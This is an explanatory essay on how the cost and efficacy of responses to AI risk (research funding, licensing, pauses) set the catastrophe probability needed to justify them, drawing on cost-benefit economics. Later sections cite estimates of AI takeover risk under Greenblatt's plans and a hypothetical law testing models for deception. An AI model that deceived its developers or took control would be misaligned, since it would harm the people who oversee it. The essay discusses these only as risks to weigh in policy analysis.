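# How the cost of a response sets the probability of AI catastrophe needed to justify it

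## Why the required probability depends on the response

How likely a danger must be to justify a precaution depends on the precaution as well as the danger. Suppose a house has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious fire over the next ten years, and such a fire would do $400,000 of harm to its residents. A $40 smoke alarm that would avert half of that harm is worth buying, because its expected benefit is a thousandth of $200,000, or $200. Rebuilding the house in concrete for $100,000 might avert all of the harm, but its expected benefit would be at most $400, so it isn't worth doing.

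The owner can also calculate how likely a fire would have to be for each purchase to break even. That probability is 1 in 5,000 for the alarm and 1 in 4 for the concrete. It depends on how much of the harm a purchase averts as well as on its price, so a cheaper purchase can require a higher probability. A $400 coat of fire-retardant paint that averts 1 percent of the harm breaks even at 1 in 10, while a $6,000 sprinkler system that averts 90 percent breaks even at about 1 in 60.

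Each response to AI risk has its own required probability, which is the lowest probability of catastrophe at which that response is worth its cost. No single level of risk makes "action" worthwhile, though people who argue about AI often talk as if one did. The required probability can be very low for a response that costs little. It is higher for a response that gives up large benefits, unless that response also removes much more of the risk. People who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore disagree about a ban, and a research grant may be worth the money even to two people whose estimates of the danger differ a hundredfold.

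### Catastrophe, compute and the price of a small risk

In these calculations, a catastrophe is an event in which AI kills at least 5 billion people. The threshold comes from Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, which also applies it to nuclear wars and pandemics. Human extinction is the extreme case. Other writers use the word for much smaller events, or for a permanent loss of human control that might involve few deaths, so a published estimate should be given with its definition. The baseline risk is the probability of catastrophe if nobody carries out the response, and a response's efficacy is the fraction of the baseline risk that it removes.

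Most of the responses concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Developers train and run them with very large amounts of compute, or processing power, which can be measured in chips or in calculations performed. Compute matters to policy partly because governments can track chips more easily than ideas.

Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, which for the house came to $400. To calculate it for deaths, governments put a monetary value on preventing one, called the value of a statistical life. This value reflects what people will pay to reduce a small risk of dying, not the worth of any particular person. Economists estimate it by asking people, or by looking at what they spend on bike helmets and how much extra pay they want for dangerous work. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to eliminate a 1-in-10,000 risk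 of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. American agencies use roughly that figure. Shulman and Thornley report that the US Department of Transportation's main value for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

Even a small risk of death can justify spending a large sum. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) multiplies a $10 million value of life by a 1 percent risk of death and gets $100,000 per person, more than the roughly $85,000 that the American economy produces per person in a year. That sum would buy protection for a whole remaining lifetime, not a single year. Jones suggests that if the danger arrives once in the next 10 to 20 years, spending 5 to 10 percent of income a year could be appropriate, before adjusting for how well the spending works.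 He compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent. He gives the comparison limited weight because the pandemic was short and few people think 4 percent was the ideal amount.

Shulman and Thornley make a similar calculation for a much smaller change. Cutting the risk of global catastrophe over a decade by a tenth of a percentage point would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest of the department's values, that is worth $1.27 trillion if the cut comes this year. Even if it comes at the end of the decade and future benefits are discounted at a steep 7 percent a year, it is worth $646 billion.

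Economists usually measure the value of a statistical life on risks of around 1 in 10,000, so applying it to a response that removes several percentage points of risk means extrapolating to a reduction hundreds of times larger. People can't pay proportionally more for that reduction, because they would run out of money. Jones's model accounts for this. At his baseline values, a simplified version of his formula gives optimal spending of 40 percent of GDP. The full solution, in which each further dollar is harder to give up and buys less safety, gives 15.8 percent. The simple multiplication is therefore most reliable for cheap responses that remove a little risk, and it probably makes very expensive ones look better than they are. However, Jones's baseline gives no weight to future generations, which lowers the spending it justifies.

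### Four responses and what they cost

Funding safety research pays for work on how to make powerful models do what their designers intend and how to understand their internal workings. Reporting rules require developers to tell a government how much compute they are using and when serious incidents occur. Licensing requires a developer to get official permission before it trains or releases a frontier model. A pause stops frontier development temporarily, while a ban stops it indefinitely.

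Pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development without necessarily stopping it, is a milder response than a pause. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, went further that month by proposing to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

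Research and reporting mostly have direct costs, meaning the money and effort that society spends whether or not a catastrophe was coming. Licensing can also make society forgo benefits, and pauses and bans certainly do. Shulman and Thornley mention that very cautious regulation might deprive people of things like consumer goods and cures for diseases. Forgone benefits count only in futures where no catastrophe would have happened, since in the others nobody would have lived to enjoy them. When the risk is low, that is nearly all futures, so the benefits forgone during a long pause can easily far exceed the cost of enforcing it.

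### How far apart the published estimates are

The best-known figures are now mainly of historical interest. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues carried out that survey in October 2023, with 2,778 participants, and reported it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which appeared in a journal only in October 2025. They asked about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", a wider category than mass death. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10 percent chance. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an article in Scientific American, criticised the survey. AI Impacts, the organisation behind it, replied in its *FAQ* that four different wordings had produced similar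 answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports newer estimates from an expert panel. Between May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel for the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. The answers depend heavily on the date and on how fast AI advances. If progress is slow, so that AI remains a capable assistant, the median estimate is 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median estimates for those years are 1, 5 and 10 percent.

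Individual estimates vary much more. Scribner (2026) collected several in *Here's how AI could kill us all* in September 2026. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99 percent. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 percent, and Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The same week, an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, as McGreevy (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*.

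Some of that spread comes from different definitions and dates rather than from disagreement, and how much to trust the estimates is a separate question. Nearly every published estimate is high enough to justify a response that requires a probability of 1 in 100,000, but only some are high enough to justify one that requires 10 percent.

One apparent solution is to fix a level of risk that society will not tolerate. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) comes close to doing this. It describes a study in which 272 specialists judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk were more than 10 percent likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years on current trends. The bar for catastrophe was much lower here: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm. One of the researchers said that people in nuclear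 power or aviation would consider risks at that level intolerable.

He may well be right, but an intolerable level of risk justifies looking for responses without yet justifying any particular one. When the specialists assumed that governments and companies had adopted reasonable, cost-effective measures, they still put five of the risks above 10 percent. Whether to go further on those five depends on what the next measure would cost and how much risk it would remove, and the 10 percent threshold doesn't account for either.

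### Two reasons for refusing to calculate

Some people hold that any non-zero risk of extinction is enough to justify a response. The best-developed case for something like this comes from strong longtermism, which holds that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. If so, as Shulman and Thornley point out, it is worth demanding extreme sacrifices from people alive today for even minuscule reductions in the risk. Their examples include paying large salaries to researchers in slightly risky fields to do something else, and building sealed colonies, perhaps deep underground, whose residents train to restart civilization. They think no democratic government could sustain such a policy, because it would lose the support of most citizens.

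There is also a difficulty that has nothing to do with voters. A long pause could carry some extinction risk of its own, for instance by holding back AI that would have helped to stop an engineered pandemic. Anyone who thinks that a non-zero risk is always decisive then has a decisive reason to pause and a decisive reason not to. The only way out is to ask which risk is bigger, and that brings the probabilities back in. (A careful longtermist does this anyway. She keeps the calculation and enters an enormous figure for the stakes, which pushes every required probability towards zero.)

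Others hold that no probability of AI catastrophe is trustworthy enough to use. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, puts the risk at 10 to 20 percent, but Scribner reports that he also told CNN that anyone who offers such numbers is making a "wild guess". Hinton doesn't conclude from this that the numbers are useless. Someone who rejected all such estimates would have to defend a cheap response by its other benefits, such as less fraud or better software, and would have no case for a costly response meant only to prevent catastrophe.

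Distrust of the probability estimates is a stronger objection to some responses than to others. To justify buying the smoke alarm, the homeowner only needs to be fairly sure that the chance of a fire is above 1 in 5,000. Shulman and Thornley say the same of their own estimates: "It often suffices that the risks exceed some low value." But if a pause is justified only when the risk is at least 10 percent, and informed people's estimates range from well under 1 percent to nearly 100 percent, then this is a serious objection to it. Carrying on isn't neutral, though, because it makes sense only if the risk is low enough, and that is a guess about the same unknown number.

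### What the calculation needs

Working out a required probability takes five inputs, none of which is the probability of catastrophe itself.

- Cost, which means the direct cost plus whatever benefits people forgo.
- Efficacy. Jones's baseline assumption is that no amount of spending could remove more than half of the risk, and the cases in which he finds spending not worthwhile mostly combine a low risk with spending that doesn't do much to reduce it.
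- Stakes: how many people would die, what value to put on each life, and whether foreigners and future generations count.
- Compliance. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* write that every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The Trump administration's objection to a pause, in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), is that "the Chinese won't pause". A restriction that binds only part of frontier development removes less risk than its text suggests, and it may move some of the work elsewhere.
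- Duration. A delay to 2040 forgoes far more than a delay of six months. The risk also has to cover the period in which the response could make a difference, and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100 is not a 10 percent chance during a two-year pause. Shulman and Thornley start from a combined risk of 17 percent over a century from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Spread evenly, that comes to about 1.85 percent per decade.

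## The break-even formula

A single division gives the break-even probability for any response to AI risk that costs the same whether or not a catastrophe was coming, as it did for the smoke alarm and the concrete house.

Write p for the baseline risk, e for the response's efficacy, L for the loss that a catastrophe would cause, and C for the cost of the response. If nobody acts, the expected loss is p × L. The response removes a fraction e of the risk, so its expected benefit is p × e × L, and it is worth its cost as long as

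p × e × L ≥ C

Dividing both sides by e × L gives the lowest p for which that holds:

required probability = C / (e × L)

Suppose a catastrophe would kill 200 million Americans. At $10 million a life, and ignoring every other kind of harm, L is $2,000 trillion. A hypothetical programme that removes 1 percent of the risk has an e × L of $20 trillion, so if it costs $2 billion, its required probability is 1 in 10,000. If it cost $2 trillion and worked no better, the required probability would be a thousand times higher, at 1 in 10. If it cost $2 billion but removed only half a percent of the risk, the required probability would double to 1 in 5,000. A tenfold mistake about efficacy therefore changes the required probability as much as a tenfold mistake about cost, and it is much easier to make, since budgets are seldom wrong by a factor of ten.

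The cost and the probability also have to cover the same period. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006), the American judge and legal economist Richard Posner illustrates this with tsunamis. He supposes that a tsunami like the one in the Indian Ocean in 2004 kills 250,000 people once a century. That averages 2,500 deaths a year, so a yearly protection budget has to be weighed against 2,500 deaths. He thinks sirens, telephone warnings and lessons in spotting the signs would easily be worth their cost. Moving people away from the coast would save more lives, but in most places it would cost more than it was worth.

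### Separating direct costs from forgone benefits

The simple formula includes the whole cost of a response, C, in every possible future. Direct costs do arise in every future, but people lose the forgone benefits only if no catastrophe was coming. We can correct this by splitting C into direct costs D and forgone benefits B, and considering futures with and without a coming catastrophe separately.

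- With probability 1 − p, no catastrophe was coming. The response costs D + B and achieves nothing.
- With probability p, a catastrophe was coming. The response costs D and prevents a loss of e × L on average.

The response breaks even when the expected gain equals the expected cost:

p × eL = D + (1 − p) × B

Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives p × (eL + B) = D + B, and so

required probability = (D + B) / (eL + B)

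People whom the response saves still have to wait for the benefits of AI, so saving them is worth a bit less than if those benefits arrived on time. L is therefore the difference in value between a catastrophe and a world that survives but gets the benefits late.

How much the correction matters depends on the size of B. Suppose a slowdown would remove 10 percent of the risk and cost almost nothing to enforce. With L still at $2,000 trillion, eL is $200 trillion. (The American economy produces roughly $28 trillion a year.)

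| Forgone benefits | Required probability, simple formula | Required probability, full formula |
|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | 1% | 1% |
| $20 trillion | 10% | 9% |
| $200 trillion | 100% | 50% |
| $2,000 trillion | 1,000% | 91% |

The simple formula is accurate enough for a response that gives up little, but it is badly misleading when the forgone benefits are comparable to the harm averted. With $200 trillion in forgone benefits, it implies that the slowdown is justified only if catastrophe is certain, when a 50 percent risk would be enough.

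Forgone benefits alone can never push the required probability above 1. If a catastrophe were certain, there would be no benefits to give up, so reducing the risk would sacrifice nothing. In the formula, B appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and the denominator is always larger by eL.

Direct costs have no such ceiling, because people pay them even when a catastrophe is certain. Once D is larger than eL, the required probability is above 1 and the response isn't worth it at any level of risk. This happens whenever efficacy is small enough. With L at $2,000 trillion, a $50 billion programme isn't worth funding at any probability if it removes less than a 40,000th of the risk.

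A response could also have negative efficacy, meaning that it adds more risk than it removes, for instance by driving the work to less careful developers. The more dangerous AI is, the more harm such a response does, so no probability justifies it. The formula will still produce a number, either above 1 or below 0, but a negative result doesn't mean that a very low probability would justify the response. Added risk that doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is, such as the risk of a pandemic that AI would have helped to stop, belongs with the direct costs, at its probability multiplied by the loss. A high enough baseline risk can outweigh it.

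### Posner's inverse analysis

In his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, Posner used the formula in reverse, a method he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. He divided what governments already spent each year on avoiding a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause, to get the annual probability that the spending implies. If the best estimate of the real probability is much higher, the government is probably spending too little. *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) long review of the book, describes the method as a variant of the Hand rule in American negligence law, under which people are liable for harm if they skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected loss.

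Posner's best example is an asteroid about two kilometres across. He assumed it would kill 1.5 billion people and valued each life at $2 million, for a total loss of $3,000 trillion. Governments were spending about $4 million a year on the danger. Dividing that spending by the loss gives an implied probability of 1 in 750 million a year. The estimated probability was about 1 in 250,000 a year, 3,000 times higher. At the estimated probability, the expected loss is $12 billion a year, as Insurance Journal (2017) calculates from the same figures.

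Posner's division leaves out how well the spending works. He compares the spending with the entire expected loss, as if $4 million a year bought complete protection. Parson objects that the right amount to spend depends on what the next dollar achieves. The right budget is zero if nothing can reduce the risk, however terrible the disaster, and far below the expected loss if a cheap measure would eliminate it. For cases in between, Parson supposes that each 1 percent increase in spending cuts the probability by a fixed percentage, a. The best budget is then a times the expected loss, so Posner's test is exactly right only when a is 1.

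This doesn't justify the asteroid budget. Spending $4 million would have been right only if a were about 1/3,000, meaning that a 1 percent increase in spending would cut the risk by only 0.0003 percent. That is hard to believe when new telescopes could find many of the asteroids that astronomers had yet to track. Parson agrees that governments should have been doing more, but points out that the calculation doesn't show what they should have done.

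Posner's other examples are shakier. For a bioterrorist attack that killed 100 million Americans, he counted $7 million per life plus $300 trillion for pain and suffering, or $1,000 trillion in all. The federal government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack, which implied a probability of 1 in 500,000. Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, a report on a talk he gave about the book, complained that he had left out spending on intelligence work, military operations and most of biotechnology. Including it, the magazine guessed, would put the implied probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. That is an increase by a factor of at least 50, with no new evidence about the threat.

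Posner made an arithmetic error in his estimate for abrupt climate change. His figures imply a probability of about 1 in 39,000 a year, but the book gives 1 in 388,000, and *Reason* reports that he used the book's number in the talk. Parson corrected the error, added spending that Posner had omitted and moved the disaster a few decades into the future. These changes raised the implied probability to about 1 in 10,000, which was within the range of expert estimates, so existing spending might have been about right.

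Posner also chose an odd value of life, cutting it to $50,000 for annual risks below one in a million. That made spending on an asteroid big enough to kill everyone look adequate, while spending on the smaller one looked too low. At $2 million a life, the larger asteroid's loss would have been 40 times greater and its implied probability 40 times lower. Parson found none of the arguments for the cut persuasive.

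These errors matter less when the gap between the implied and estimated probabilities is very wide. Sizable errors in the estimates of costs, lives and efficacy can close a tenfold gap but not a 3,000-fold one.

### Airport body scanners

American regulators use a similar calculation when they can't put a figure on a rule's benefits. The White House Office of Management and Budget tells them to work out how small those benefits could be before the rule stopped being worthwhile, which it calls threshold or break-even analysis. The method suits counterterrorism, where nobody has a reliable estimate of how often attacks will occur. RAND's *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, for example, applies it to a proposal about which documents travellers must show at US land borders.

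The Transportation Security Administration's *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016) is the rule on body scanners at American airports. The 2013 draft had no break-even analysis, but the agency added one after public comment. It compared the scanners' estimated cost of $204.57 million a year with the cost of a suicide bombing on each of five types of aircraft.

One of them is the Airbus A320, which carries 156 people when full and is 85 percent full on average, so a bomb would kill about 133 people. At $9.1 million a life, that is $1.21 billion. The aircraft and the emergency response add $98 million, bringing the total to about $1.3 billion. Dividing this by the annual cost of the scanners shows that they pay for themselves if they prevent one such attack every 6.4 years. The figure is one every 5.25 years for the smallest aircraft the agency considered and one every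 23.5 years for the giant Airbus A380.

This figure is the number of attacks that the scanners would have to prevent, which depends on both how often bombers try and how often scanners stop them. Converting it into a required probability of attack therefore takes a separate estimate of the scanners' efficacy. If they stop half of the bombers who would otherwise succeed, one such bomber has to try every 3.2 years for the scanners to meet the A320 figure. If they stop a tenth, one has to try roughly every eight months. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) makes the general point that break-even analysis doesn't itself establish a link between a rule and its expected benefits.

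The Transportation Security Administration also made an error in the other direction by leaving out the wider economic damage from an attack, including the effects of people becoming afraid to fly. Counting that damage would make L larger, so the scanners would need to prevent fewer attacks to break even.

### A $400 billion programme

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments could justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes without adopting any new moral theory, by using the cost-benefit analysis that agencies already apply to transport and environmental rules. They think this spending would save American lives more cheaply than many of those rules do.

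They propose a ten-year American programme against engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion. The items they list come to about $320 billion. Nearly $300 billion of that is for biology, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines and a network to detect new pathogens in waterways and sewage. Measures against nuclear war would cost up to $10 billion, and AI safety and governance would also cost up to $10 billion.

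They expect the programme to reduce the risk by at least a tenth of a percentage point, which they value at $646 billion on their most cautious assumptions. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. The benefit to those people alone is $517 billion, so the programme passes a cost-benefit test even if it ignores the benefits to everyone else.

Their figures also give a required probability. They put the combined risk at 1.85 percent per decade, so removing a tenth of a percentage point means the programme has an efficacy of about 5 percent. On the cautious assumptions, it then breaks even at a combined risk of about 1.1 percent per decade. They describe the programme as passing comfortably, but it would fail if the baseline risk were 40 percent lower than theirs and its efficacy stayed the same.

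However, they think a reduction of half a percentage point is more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life, and a discount rate of 3 percent a year instead of 7, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. Under these central assumptions, the required probability is about 0.09 percent per decade, or 1 in 1,100, which is about one-twelfth of the probability required under the cautious assumptions.

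The size of the reduction is the least certain part. Shulman and Thornley say they don't have room to defend it in full. They ask the reader to imagine a vast number of worlds that match what we know about ours, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in every thousand. That seems plausible, but it is a judgement about how well the programme would work, and anyone who rejects it can reject the conclusion without disputing the baseline risk.

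Part of the programme doesn't depend on that judgement. Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, so cutting the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley project that their pandemic measures would cost less than this and probably achieve more. Side benefits of this kind don't depend on a global catastrophe, so they are subtracted from the direct cost. If they cover all of it, and the response forgoes nothing, the required probability is zero.

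The result also depends on whose lives L includes. A measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by the same tenth of a point would be too expensive for the United States on the cautious assumptions. A group of countries could still justify sharing the cost, because L would then include all their citizens. Counting future generations makes L larger still. Jones counts them in his spending model by adding a term for their welfare to the value of people's remaining years of life.

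### Assumptions that can fail

Both formulas are risk-neutral, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5 billion people counts as exactly as bad as the certain loss of 5 million. Many people would consider the gamble worse, since the world could recover from losing 5 million. Someone who would pay twice the expected loss to avoid the gamble should double L, which halves the required probability in the simple formula. Economists try to measure how much risk people will tolerate, and the American Economic Association mentions stock market returns and surveys of well-being as sources. But risk aversion doesn't always favour precaution, because the cost of a ban is also uncertain and could be enormous.

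Under risk neutrality, only the average of a person's probability estimates matters, so someone who gives equal weight to 0.1 percent and 20 percent can use about 10 percent.

The formulas also assume that each response is small compared with the economy, but many small responses can use up people's money just as one large response can. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a society facing several possible catastrophes shouldn't necessarily avert them all, even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds the cost. Suppose there are ten dangers, each with a remedy that costs 12 percent of national income. Each remedy might be worth its cost on its own, but no country could pay for all ten. A very expensive response to AI therefore has to be better than doing nothing and also compete for money with responses to pandemics and nuclear war.

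Finally, the cost of a response may depend on the risk in ways that the formulas leave out. The full formula accounts for the fact that forgone benefits disappear if a catastrophe was coming, but it otherwise holds D and B fixed as p varies. Yet what makes AI more dangerous may also make it more useful. Consider the slowdown that forgoes $20 trillion and has a required probability of 9 percent. Suppose a forecaster raises her estimate of the risk from 5 to 12 percent because AI is improving faster than she expected. If faster progress also means that the slowdown would forgo $40 trillion, the required probability rises to 17 percent and her estimate is still too low. If she had raised her estimate because a promising safety technique had failed, the forgone benefits might not have changed, and 12 percent would be enough.

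## Estimating how much risk a response removes

A response's expected benefit depends as much on its efficacy as on the baseline risk, but people argue far more about the risk. Researchers can ask anyone for a probability of catastrophe, and the news media report the answers. Efficacy is harder to ask about, because the question has to specify what the response is, who would enforce it and how long it would last.

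### Gloor's pause at a 5 percent risk

Some critics of a pause say that it's such an extreme measure that only great confidence in disaster could justify it. Lukas Gloor (2024), in *AI pause can be the best course of action*, replies that they are concentrating on the wrong number. Suppose the baseline risk is only 5 percent, and there is a robust argument that a five-year pause would cut it to 4 percent. Gloor thinks the pause would clearly be worth it, even though some people would die preventable deaths in the meantime. (He puts the baseline risk at 70 percent himself, but the argument doesn't depend on that.)

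The conclusion depends on the cost of the pause, which Gloor doesn't estimate. If a catastrophe would cost the United States $2,000 trillion, as in the earlier examples, removing one percentage point of risk is worth $20 trillion. The pause would then break even at a cost of about $21 trillion in forgone benefits, or 15 percent of what the American economy would produce in five years. A pause on only frontier models might cost less, but probably not if those models were about to transform the economy.

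The baseline risk also limits how much risk any pause can remove. At a baseline of 5 percent, Gloor's pause removes a fifth of the risk, or one percentage point. At 0.5 percent, an equally effective pause would remove 0.1 points, worth $2 trillion, and even a perfect one would remove only 0.5 points. One commenter told Gloor that 5 percent was higher than many sceptics would accept. Gloor replied that his argument was conditional on that figure, and that he wouldn't count estimates far below it as reasonable. Someone who does consider such estimates reasonable can accept his reasoning and still reject the pause.

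Another commenter objected to the timing. If campaigners tried and failed to stop a model and nothing terrible happened, people might ridicule the idea of pausing by the time a dangerous model arrived. The essay *AI pause* instead argues for pausing as soon as possible, because stopping takes time and having paused once would make it much easier to pause again. Two people who both put the risk at 5 percent could easily disagree in this way about how effective an early pause would be.

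### Breaking efficacy into steps

One way to estimate efficacy is to list the steps that have to go right and give each a probability or a share. For example, a hypothetical law might require developers to test each new model for signs of deception and hold back any that fail.

- Adoption: there is a 40 percent chance that the law passes.
- Obedience: if it passes, developers who account for 70 percent of the risk obey it.
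- The right hazard: half of their share of the risk comes from deceptive models. The rest comes from things the test doesn't look for, such as terrorists using AI to design a virus.
- Changing the outcome: in a fifth of the cases where a deceptive model would have caused a catastrophe, the test catches it and the developer fixes the problem.

Multiplying the last three steps gives 7 percent, the law's efficacy once it is in force. At a baseline risk of 5 percent, the law removes 0.35 percentage points of that risk.

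Including the first step, the 40 percent chance of adoption, lowers the figure to 2.8 percent, but a legislator deciding how to vote should leave it out. Nobody pays for the law if it fails, so the chance of adoption reduces the expected cost and the expected benefit by the same proportion, and the required probability doesn't change. A campaign group should include the chance of adoption, because it spends its own money whether or not the law passes.

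Forecasters need to estimate the probability of each step assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded. A country that passes a strict law has probably had a scare, so it is more likely than usual to enforce the law. A forecaster who ignores this will underestimate how much risk the response removes.

The result is also very uncertain. Suppose obedience is between 50 and 90 percent, the share from deceptive models is between 30 and 70 percent, and the chance of changing the outcome is between 5 and 40 percent. Efficacy then ranges from 0.75 percent to 25 percent. Most of this spread comes from the chance of changing the outcome, for which there is the least evidence.

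A chain of this kind can't produce a negative number, so it leaves out any risk that the response adds. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a global pause that achieves its advocates' goals is unlikely ever to be established, which would lower the product of the chain. It also argues that the institutions needed to enforce such a pause would create an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny, which would need a separate term.

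A response can also add risk if it fails partway. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a discussion of a proposed international slowdown, raises the possibility that the deal collapses and sets off a faster and more dangerous race than there would have been without it. That would matter most if shortages of compute would otherwise have kept progress gradual and the risk modest, say 10 percent. Suppose a deal that held would cut the risk to 4 percent, while one that collapsed would raise it to 25 percent. The deal would reduce the risk overall only if its chance of holding were above about 71 percent. These figures assume that speed is a major cause of the risk, which is in doubt.

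### Estimates of the risk under different plans

Another approach is to ask an expert how dangerous AI would be under each of several plans and compare the answers. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) does this for the risk that AI systems take over against their developers' wishes. The four plans and a fifth, Plan E, range from strong international cooperation to almost no effort. Charbel Raphael lists the risk under each plan beside a probability that the world ends up in that scenario.

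| Plan | Who acts, and the time available for safety work | Chance of scenario | Risk of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries together; 10 years | 5% | 7% |
| B | The US government; 1 to 3 years | 10% | 13% |
| C | The leading AI company; 2 to 9 months | 25% | 20% |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited compute | 45% | 45% |
| E | Almost nobody | 15% | 75% |

Weighting each risk by the chance of its scenario gives an overall risk of about 38 percent.

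How much risk a response removes depends on the starting point. Moving from Plan D to Plan C removes 25 percentage points, or 56 percent of the risk under Plan D. Moving from Plan B to Plan A removes only 6 points, though that is 46 percent of the risk under Plan B. If every Plan D scenario became a Plan C scenario, the overall risk would fall by 11 points, whereas turning every Plan B scenario into Plan A would lower it by 0.6 points. This helps explain why Greenblatt thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D, although Plan A is the safest.

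These are one researcher's judgments, and the differences between them may overstate what the plans achieve. A world where rival governments agree to go slowly for ten years is probably more careful in other ways too, which would account for some of its lower risk. A takeover might also kill far fewer than 5 billion people.

### Bounds on efficacy

Sometimes a rough upper limit is enough. A response can't remove risk from developers who ignore it or from hazards it doesn't address, so the imaginary testing law could remove at most 35 percent of the risk, however good the tests were. Jones sets a similar limit by assuming that spending could remove at most half of the risk.

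It also helps to know how small efficacy could be before a response stopped being worthwhile. Rearranging the full break-even formula gives

lowest worthwhile efficacy = [D + (1 − p) × B] / (p × L)

With L still at $2,000 trillion, a slowdown that forgoes $20 trillion and costs almost nothing to enforce must remove 4 percent of the risk to be worthwhile if the baseline risk is 20 percent. The required share rises to 19 percent at a baseline risk of 5 percent, and to 99 percent at a risk of 1 percent. Below that, even a slowdown that eliminated the risk wouldn't be worth it. A $2 billion research programme only has to remove a 50,000th of the risk when the risk is 5 percent, so a very rough estimate of its effectiveness may be enough to decide whether it is justified.

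### When efficacy falls as the risk rises

So far, efficacy has stayed fixed while the baseline risk changed, but the two may well be linked. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. If it is very hard, the risk is high, but a two-year delay may not be nearly long enough to solve it. If it is easy, there is little risk to remove. A delay helps most when alignment is hard enough that developers would fail if they rushed, but easy enough that they would succeed with the extra time.

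Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Difficulty of alignment | Probability | Risk without delay | Share removed by delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 1% | 50% |
| Moderate | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Very hard | 10% | 90% | 5% |

The average baseline risk is 18.6 percent, and the delay removes 5.25 percentage points of it, an efficacy of 28 percent. Averaging the last column would give 45.5 percent and overstate the benefit by about 60 percent, because the delay is least effective where most of the risk is.

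If bad news about alignment raises the probability of "very hard" to 30 percent and lowers that of "easy" to 40 percent, the baseline risk nearly doubles, to 36.4 percent. But the delay then removes 6.05 percentage points, only slightly more than before. A forecaster who becomes more worried because of such news has much less reason to change her mind about the delay than the simple formula implies.

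### Gan's model of a risk ceiling and a deadline

Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents an economic model that includes this dependence on research. Its main inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation. The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control.

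An AI lab divides its growing supply of compute among serving customers, making its models more capable and safety research. At any moment it faces a hazard, the monthly rate at which catastrophe arrives if it hasn't happened yet:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S)

State hazard is the danger of operating an AI system of a given capability, and it builds up over time. Step hazard is the danger of training a more capable system, and its total depends on how far capability advances, not on how long that takes. Each increase of 0.69 in S, the stock of safety knowledge, halves the hazard. In the main version of the model this protection lasts, so lessons from a weak system work just as well on a much stronger one.

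If the hazards over the whole period add up to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A total of 1.386 gives the 75 percent probability. Three-quarters of that total comes from the last three months, when the models are most capable.

Gan supposes that a regulator promises to keep the hazard at or below 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. The regulator also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, since a rival would need about a year to catch up. Development can therefore take at most 30 months.

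Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. Gan measures it relative to a central value he calls the fitted productivity, and finds the minimum as follows.

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. It has to halve about 5.84 times.
2. At the fitted productivity, with all compute going to safety research, each halving takes about 2.94 months. The lab therefore needs at least 17.2 months.
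3. If research is less productive, it takes proportionally longer. The work fits into 30 months only if productivity is at least 17.2/30, or 0.57 times the fitted value.

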